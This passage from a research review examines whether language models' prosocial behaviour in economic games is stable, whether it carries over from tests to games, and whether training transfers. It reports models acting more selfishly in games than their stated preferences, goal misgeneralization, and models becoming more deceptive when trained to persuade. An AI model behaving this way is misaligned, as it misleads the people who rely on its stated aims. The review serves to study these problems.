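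To compare the tests with the games, the researchers described both with one utility function:

utility = w × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights on money, equality and the environment are w, q and e, and their sizes add up to 1. Altruism, a, is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's payoff. A model with a = 0 puts weight only on its own payoff, and one with a = 0.5 weights both payoffs equally.

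In the earlier public goods game, each token in the pot returns 0.7 tokens to each of two players, so contributing a token costs the player 0.3 and gives the partner 0.7. If only money matters, contributing is worthwhile when 0.7a > 0.3(1 − a), that is, when a > 0.3.

A low contribution can also be a mistake, so the researchers estimated five kinds of imperfection together with the preferences. A model might give less weight to later rounds, look only one round ahead, tend to repeat its last action, or sometimes choose at random. The fifth parameter, precision, measures how reliably it picks the better of two options. Apart from the other imperfections, the odds of choosing the better option are

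exp(precision × difference in utility) to 1

In the example, a model with a = 0.5 gains 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2 tokens of utility by contributing all 10 tokens instead of none, or 0.2 in the researchers' units of 10 tokens. With a precision of 20, it would favour contributing everything over contributing nothing by about 55 to 1. With a precision of 5, the odds would be only 2.7 to 1, and anyone who saw one of its many mistakes might think it selfish. Such mistakes become rarer when more depends on the choice, whereas a selfish model contributes little even when its partner would gain a great deal. To distinguish a model that makes many mistakes from a selfish one, the researchers used 500 versions of each game and ran 100 of them ten times.

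### Generous in tests, selfish in games

In the tests, all three models weighted the recipient's payoff about as much as their own, but in all three games their estimated altruism was close to zero. In the public goods example, the test estimate predicts that a model will contribute everything, while the game estimate predicts that it will contribute nothing. Concern for the environment was also lower in the games than in the tests, in some cases almost zero, and concern for equality was negligible in both settings.

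Different preferences can lead to the same choice, so Abels and colleagues also checked whether the gap affected behaviour. They used each model's test answers to predict its choices in the final round of each game. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than its test answers predicted. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of their money and left the partner with little.

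In human studies, a generous person may hold back because they expect the partner to be selfish, but that explanation doesn't work well here because the prompt included the partner's exact rule. Poor planning can't explain the gap either, since nothing comes after the final round. In the public goods game, working out the effect of a contribution didn't require understanding the partner's rule, because each token lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.3 and raises the partner's by 0.7 whatever the partner does.

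Reciprocity remains a possible explanation, because the utility function has no term for it. A model might be generous to a passive recipient but not to a partner who contributes nothing, and the estimates pool games with generous and stingy partners. The wording may matter too. Asking how much to give a passive recipient resembles a request for charity, while a game with rounds and scores may suggest that the point is to earn as much as possible. The researchers used only one description of each game, so they can't rule out an effect of wording.

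For most choices in other games, Blanco and her co-authors could at least predict roughly how many people would make them. The models' test answers don't correctly predict even how generous the models are on average.

### Predicting one game from another

A model's choices in one game predicted its play in other games better than the tests did. For this part of the experiment, the researchers gave the models 23 personas, which are written instructions about what to care about. One persona cared only about its own payoff, and another only about the environment. The models mostly followed these instructions. Estimated altruism in the games averaged 0.05 under personas meant to ignore the partner's payoff and 0.93 under those meant to value only the partner's payoff. Some instructions worked less well in particular games. Under the purely environmental persona, the average weight on the environment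 was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma but 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma.

The researchers then used the preferences and imperfections they had estimated in one game, unchanged, to predict the choices of the same model with the same persona in another. They compared these predictions with those of a nearly flawless planner that had exactly the preferences the persona described. Across three models and six pairings of one game with another, the estimates from the other game predicted the model's choices at least as accurately as the planner did in 15 of 18 comparisons. They were slightly less accurate in the other three: Qwen's two transfers to the common-pool dilemma, and Muse's transfer from that game to the public goods game.

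The transferred estimates also gave higher probabilities to the models' choices than the planner did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the planner makes almost no allowance for mistakes and so predicts very badly whenever a model makes one. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma best predicted play in both of the other games, perhaps because it resembles each of them. Players give something up immediately when they contribute, as in the public goods game, and restraint can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool dilemma.

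These results aren't comparable to the correlation of about 0.4 between people's choices in different games. The personas ranged from complete selfishness to complete selflessness, which makes high correlations easy to get. Every game's prompt also included the same instructions, so much of the consistency may come from the model following them.

However, the models seem to carry more than their instructions from one game to another. A persona's estimated concern for equality in one game usually matched its estimate in another game more closely than it matched the instructions, so the models departed from their instructions in similar ways in different games.

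### How the type of game and the threat of elimination change moral choices

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models, all available by early 2025, play repeated two-player games with explicit moral stakes. In one story, two companies chose between a cheap, polluting cleaning product and a safe one. Each story had a prisoner's dilemma version and a public goods version, and the main experiments paired the model with an opponent that always cooperated or always defected. In some simulations, the game ended early if the model's payoff fell below a threshold.

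The models made the moral choice between 7.9% (Qwen-3-235B) and 76.3% (GPT-4o-mini) of the time. Every model was less moral in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, and less moral when it risked elimination. The prisoner's dilemma allows no partial cooperation, which explains some of the difference between the games. When the researchers counted only full contributions as moral, GPT-4o's score in the public goods game fell sharply, but the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may also make defection seem legitimate, because the prompt must list it as one of two options.

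To compare these influences, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict moral choices from the conditions of each run. For the four language models they report in most detail, the type of game accounted for 26% to 53% of the total importance of all the conditions. The 53% is for Llama, but the conditions together explained only about a quarter of the variation in its behaviour. The threat of elimination accounted for 14% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 8% in DeepSeek-R1, and had no clear importance in the other two. In a small check with two models, rewording the prompts changed moral scores by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

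The moral stories raised every model's rate of cooperation but left the models in much the same order, which is consistency in the sense used for people. When the nine models played the games without a story, their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 34%. The rank correlation between these rates and the models' moral choices in the stories is about 0.91. This is far higher than the correlations between people's single decisions in different games, partly because averaging over many decisions removes most of the noise, and partly because the underlying games were the same.

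### Playing a game can change the test answers

Test answers can also depend on what the model has just done. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, discussed in the previous section, tested models' traits with yes-or-no questions before and after five rounds of a three-player dilemma. A trait score of 1 meant every answer matched the trait. After playing, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored between 0.09 and 0.19 higher on each of the four antisocial traits, which included psychopathy and a belief that the ends justify the means. Qwen2.5-72B scored lower on three of the four. On the six prosocial traits, gpt-oss-120b scored higher on four.

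The drop in Llama-3.3-70B's agreeableness also depended on the other players' instructions. It was 0.17 when all three players had the same neutral instructions, and 0.32 when one of the others had instructions to win by any means and lie if necessary.

These changes resemble human spillover, but like the effects of the written lessons in the previous section, they should disappear in a new conversation. It is also unclear how much of the change the games themselves caused. The study's prompt described even the neutral players as "competitive", and repeating that prompt during play generally made the models' answers more antisocial. The researchers also didn't test an equally long conversation without a game. Abels and colleagues gave the tests and the games in separate conversations, so order effects like these can't explain the gap they found.

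### Cooperating when it helps nobody

A model can also be consistent because it ignores the incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a larger collective-risk dilemma. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 units in total, everyone lost their remaining units with a known probability, p.

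If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) on average, so the group does better on average by meeting the target only if p is above one half. At a risk of 10%, each player keeps 36 on average if nobody contributes, so even an unselfish player who wants the highest expected total should hope that nobody does.

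In groups made up of copies of one model, four of the five models contributed almost the same amount at low risk as at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain this, but it can't explain why four of the models also contributed at zero risk, when contributions protected nobody and the money was lost.

The researchers also tried a neutrally worded version telling the model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player.

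| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone made little difference at zero risk. Stating the goal almost eliminated Claude's and Gemini's pointless contributions, which shows they could recognise that contributing was useless, but they still contributed the full share at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the full share at high risk. Grok's contributions barely changed across conditions.

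When asked separately, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly correctly identified whether meeting the target or keeping the money paid better on average. Their answers changed with the risk but their contributions did not, so a lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main problem. People in an earlier experiment with the same rules responded more to the risk, with half of the groups meeting the target at 90% risk and none at 10%.

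The models did adapt somewhat. When Huynh and colleagues paired each model with scripted partners who always contributed the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, while the level of risk explained at most 5%. With partners who always contributed 4, three models contributed almost nothing more once the target was certain to be reached, but Qwen3-235B and Grok contributed another 8 and 16 units on average. Some of these extra contributions may reflect poor arithmetic, since the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

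### Telling a stable aim from a fixed habit

A model with a stable aim should change its behaviour when the aim calls for it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a useful contrast to Huynh's experiment in *CoopEval*, although the aim they tested was selfish. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. When the models played each game only once, the five newer models defected almost every time. Taken alone, those results are consistent with a fixed habit of defecting.

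The researchers then changed the incentives by letting players meet repeatedly, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that paid others for cooperating. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3. By the same calculation as for tit-for-tat earlier, a selfish player whose partner would respond to betrayal by defecting permanently should cooperate if the chance of another round is above one half. The researchers set that chance at 0.8. A selfish player should therefore defect in a single round and cooperate in repeated play, which is broadly how the models behaved. They acted less like selfish players when they met new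 partners each round and could see those partners' records. Cooperation then tended to be higher when another round was less likely, whereas a selfish player would cooperate more when another round was more likely.

We can't tell from a high moral score whether an agent is pursuing an aim or cooperating out of habit, and the same is true of the low regret of Tennant's rule-based agents. In the experiment by Backmann and colleagues, a program that cooperated every time without reading the prompt would have scored 100%. GPT-4o behaved similarly before Lu and her co-authors trained it, cooperating almost regardless of the payoffs.

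The more informative experiments include situations where the usual cooperative act stops helping. Huynh and colleagues removed the risk and also observed contributions after the outcome was certain. Abels and colleagues included public goods games in which contributions helped the partner but harmed the environment, and others in which contributing could lower the players' combined earnings because returns were unequal. A habitual contributor would give in all of these games, while a model acting to help the partner, protect the environment or raise combined earnings would give in only some of them.

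No experiment discussed here has shown that an ordinary model has a stable prosocial aim. Huynh and colleagues could test for one by telling their models that only the group's total earnings matter. A model that understood this aim would contribute its share at 90% risk. At 10% risk it would keep its money, as a selfish model would. If it contributed 20 units at both risk levels, it would be following a habit of contributing a fair share, or avoiding risk at the group's expense.

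## What the human findings imply for trained agents

Human behaviour in economic games gives some reason to expect that an agent trained to be prosocial in one game will be prosocial in others, and some reason to doubt it. The optimistic argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who are more prosocial than others in one game tend to be more prosocial in other games.
2. They are consistent because something general, such as a disposition or a habit, affects their choices in many games.
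3. Training on one game can give an agent something equally general.
4. An agent trained to be prosocial in one game will therefore tend to be prosocial in others.

The pessimistic argument starts from the same experiments:

1. Even people are only partly consistent, with a typical correlation of about 0.4 between games.
2. An agent trained on one game has much narrower experience than a person.
3. Behaviour learned from narrower experience carries over less.
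4. An agent trained on one game will therefore be less consistent than people are.

The human experiments support the first premise of each argument. They offer less support for the later premises, which are mostly about what training does, because few of the experiments trained their participants.

### Why human correlations say little about training

A correlation between games measures whether people keep the same rank in both, not whether training in one game changes behaviour in another. Suppose a developer trains 100 agents, and all of them then give half their coins as dictator and contribute everything in a public goods game. The training has carried over completely, but the correlation can't be calculated because the agents don't differ.

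Generosity can also correlate across games when training in one has not carried over to the other. Suppose 100 agents differ in generosity and rank in the same order in both games. If training then raises every agent's dictator gift by 2 coins but changes nothing in the public goods game, the correlation stays exactly as high as before.

Trained agents could therefore fall below or above the figure of 0.4, and the ranking of the language models that Backmann and colleagues tested was far more stable than that of people.

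Spillover experiments are better evidence that prosocial dispositions carry over, because researchers randomly assigned people to different experiences and found differences in their later generosity. But those people had been sharing all their lives, and the first game may only have prompted a habit they already had.

### What people and language models bring to a game

People have years of practice with family, colleagues and strangers, where an act that helps in one situation can do harm in another. An agent trained from scratch on one payoff table has had no chance to learn when cooperating stops being useful, so the pessimist's worry about narrow experience is reasonable for such agents.

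Language models learn from human writing that includes arguments about fairness and stories about betrayal, so training on a game might only need to strengthen something the model already has. Two studies fit this idea. *Pedagogical Games* found fewer harmful actions in unrelated tasks. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B on one cooperation game, then placed 100 copies in Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents compete for resources and trade in pairs. Although the prompt told them to exploit others, they behaved very differently on all five measures from 100 untrained copies with the same prompt.

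The effects of narrow training can also spread beyond the training task, as they did when Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed code. How far they spread seems to depend on both what the model already knows and how varied the training is.

However, a model may carry over things from text that its trainers don't want. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), objects that looked like goals but gave no reward, such as keys, still influenced a model's route through a grid. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

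*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a pattern of internal activity increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Strengthening the same pattern in the stag hunt led to more choices of hare, the uncooperative option. The pattern affected choices in both games, but it doesn't look like a general wish to cooperate.

### Why success in one game leaves the aim undetermined

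The optimist's third premise faces a more basic problem, which AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on a video game in which it earned points only by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and went to the end. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this example to explain how models can acquire goals that their developers did not intend.

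Langosco and colleagues suggest that two conditions are necessary for an agent to learn the wrong aim. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that work elsewhere, and pursuing some other aim must earn reward in training but not reliably do so later. Even under these conditions the agent may learn the intended aim, because the outcome also depends on which aim is easiest for it to learn.

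It can be hard to predict which feature of a goal a trained agent will learn to pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 100 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, and these agents were generally guided more by shape. Neither reward favoured colour over shape, so the difference must have come from other details of the agents or their training.

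Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the problem can arise even when the reward is correct throughout. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to do so by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following the partner and losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

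Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill, as when their agent got stuck after they turned its view upside down. They count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally define as being able to learn it quickly with a little tuning. By that standard, we can't yet say whether the utilitarian agents trained by Tennant and colleagues had the wrong goal when they kept cooperating in the defective coordination game. Their small model may have been unable to work out the players' combined payoffs. Researchers could check by training it briefly on that game and seeing how quickly it improves.

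In either case, training on the prisoner's dilemma could not have determined which aim the agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines training as ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both in every training situation. The prisoner's dilemma that Tennant and colleagues used is ambiguous in this way between wanting the highest total, wanting the partner to do well and simply liking the cooperative action, and more rounds of the same game can't remove the ambiguity.

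### How many different games does training need?

Adding a few games in which these aims conflict may not be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent can pursue the wrong aim and still do almost perfectly in training if such games are rare. Suppose 5% of training games are like defective coordination, and an agent that always cooperates earns nothing in them. Its average reward is then only 5% below the maximum. If training stops once the agent is within 5% of the maximum, it may never learn to do anything else.

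In their maze experiments, ordinary training needed about 1% of such situations in one environment and about 10% in two others. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% greatly improved results in the coin game. These percentages come from small agents in simple mazes, so we can't infer from them how many games a language model would need.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose concentrating training on the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible policy. An agent that always cooperates has no shortfall in the prisoner's dilemma, measured by the pair's total payoff, but a large one in defective coordination. The method would therefore keep selecting defective coordination until the agent stopped cooperating there.

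This usually worked better than ordinary training in the mazes, but it did worse in one case where the researchers estimated the shortfall poorly. It also requires a correct reward for every new situation and a way to generate the situations that matter. The utilitarian reward in a payoff table is the sum of two numbers, but outside games, working out who gains and who loses may be the hardest part.

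### When later training rewards selfishness

Even an agent with the right aim may lose it in later training. Developers often train a model in several stages, and a company could take a cooperative model and train it further to make money.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several language models in three repeated social dilemmas, with each agent learning to increase its own earnings. The models started with cooperative tendencies, but their average earnings fell to the level of greedy play in all three games.

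In one of the games, two players divide items that they value differently. In a simplified version, there are 10 hats and 10 books. Each hat is worth 10 points to the first player and 1 to the second, and each book is worth 1 point to the first and 10 to the second. If both players ask only for the items they value most, each earns 100 points. If both ask for everything, they split each kind of item equally and earn 55 each. If only one asks for everything, that player earns 105 and the other earns 50. Asking for everything therefore earns a player 5 more points whatever the other does, but if both do it, each earns 45 fewer than if neither had.

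The outcome depends on the learning method as well as the payoffs. Piche and colleagues also trained agents with Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how each action affects the other player. It strengthens actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. Agents trained this way earned more together and resisted exploitation by greedy players.

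Agents may also retain some of their earlier training after they are retrained. Brown and Young trained many of their agents to find one object and then another, and features of the first object still attracted the agents even when the second object lacked them. This fits the hint that the agents Tennant and colleagues retrained kept some of their selfishness. Early moral training might likewise partly survive later selfish training. But Brown and Young studied small image-processing networks, and a version of their predictive model that left out the order of training did nearly as well as the full one.

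The spillover experiments show that people also adapt to selfish incentives. But after the experiment, people return to lives that usually reward cooperation, while a model's new weights persist until somebody changes them. Instructions may not be enough to counteract selfish training. The models that El and Zou trained to win over audiences became more deceptive even though their prompts told them to be truthful.

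### One policy in many copies

People who misjudge a new situation usually do so in different ways, so their mistakes partly cancel out in a large group. Copies of one agent make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 100 people has an independent 10% chance of exploiting a partner in some new game. The expected number who do so is 10, and the actual number will rarely be far from that. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that training has given an agent an aim that leads to exploitation, and a company runs 100 copies of it. The expected number is still 10, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100.

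If p is the chance that any one agent exploits its partner, n the number of agents and r the correlation between their behaviour, the standard deviation of the share that do so is

√(p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

For 100 agents and p = 0.1, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points if the agents are independent and 30 if they are identical. Even a correlation of 0.1 between agents raises it from 3 to about 10.

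In practice, copies would not behave identically, because their prompts and partners would differ. People's behaviour isn't fully independent either, as the differences between cities in antisocial punishment show. Shared behaviour also means that one correction can repair every copy. Good behaviour may spread between agents too. *You Only Align Once* found that adding one agent trained to cooperate to a group of LLaMA models raised cooperation from 65% to 92%. But copies behave less independently of one another than people do, so it isn't safe to assume that good agents will always outnumber bad ones.

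### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that was one of the broadest tests of language-model agents in unfamiliar social situations. The contest used Concordia, a text-based simulator in which a language model serves as game master and decides the results of agents' actions. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all built on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams competed by writing code that controlled an agent's memory and its reasoning before each action.

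The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike and negotiated an alliance between villages. They also took part in a reality show built around the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. Teams could practise on public versions of these scenarios, but the organisers evaluated their agents on 14 unseen ones with new places, times and characters.

Each scenario used one of two modes. In resident mode, most players were copies of the team's agent, which tested whether their cooperation could survive a few outsiders. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with other players' ways of cooperating.

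Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores approached 0.9 in one scenario but tended to be lower where agents had to persuade others, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour.

Rankings also changed with the partners. When the finalists played each other, the agent that came first in the main evaluation ranked last of six on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, and fourth on three other ranking methods. An agent that had been fourth on Elo in the main evaluation ranked first on all four methods.

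The contest is good evidence that success in familiar scenarios doesn't guarantee success in new ones. Several participants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting to those scenarios may explain the low scores better than a general limit on language models does. They also tested only one small model, which sometimes produced irrelevant answers.

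However, the contest doesn't measure a prosocial disposition, because the organisers scored each agent on its own results, in scenarios designed so that cooperating usually helped it. A selfish agent that was good at finding mutually beneficial deals could have outscored a generous but clumsy one. The winning agent's designers told it to look for common ground without forgetting its own profit.

### A test that could support a claim of transfer

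To show that a prosocial aim has carried over, researchers need games in which rival aims require different actions. They can tell several such aims apart with two of the games that Tennant and colleagues used, if the partner is predictable. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a partner who always defects gives the agent 0 and the partner 4, while defecting gives each 1. In their chicken game, cooperating with a partner who always cooperates gives each 2, while defecting gives the agent 4 and the partner 1.

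| What the agent has learned | Prisoner's dilemma, partner always defects | Chicken, partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Copy the partner's last move | Defect | Cooperate |
| Never defect against a cooperator | Either | Cooperate |
| Maximise the pair's total | Cooperate | Defect |
| Maximise own points | Defect | Defect |

Two games are not enough to distinguish an agent that cares only about equal earnings from one that copies its partner, because both would make the same choices. A third game could separate them if cooperating with a cooperator earned the agent 4 and the partner 2, while defecting earned both 3. Researchers should write down the choices they expect from each aim before running the test, or they could find an aim to fit almost any result.

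The test should also reverse the payoffs in some games, so that the action that used to help the partner now hurts them. An agent that has learned to pick a particular word or position will keep picking it, while an agent with a prosocial aim will switch. Randomizing the actions' names and order, and describing some games as everyday situations, would help rule out other shortcuts.

Some changes to a game's payoffs should not affect how an agent plays. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* doubles every payoff and adds 1, which leaves the best choice and every prediction in the table the same. An agent that changed its behaviour would therefore be responding to the size of the numbers instead of their consequences.

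Partners should include players that always cooperate, players that always defect, players that retaliate, unfamiliar models and copies of the agent. Copies are important because two agents can each follow a sensible rule and still get stuck in a bad outcome.

Researchers also need to train many agents separately. Having one agent play a thousand games measures that agent's behaviour precisely, but the agent is only one result of the training method. If five separately trained agents all passed, the method could still fail about 45% of the time, because a method with that failure rate would produce five passes in a row about once in 20 attempts. Lowering that upper limit to 5% would take 59 passes without a failure. Comparing the trained agents with untrained copies, and with copies trained on neutral rewards, would show how much of the behaviour came from the moral training.

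Finally, researchers should repeat the whole test after training the agents further on selfish payoffs. An agent might pass every game right after its moral training but fail most of them after a few hundred rounds of this further training.
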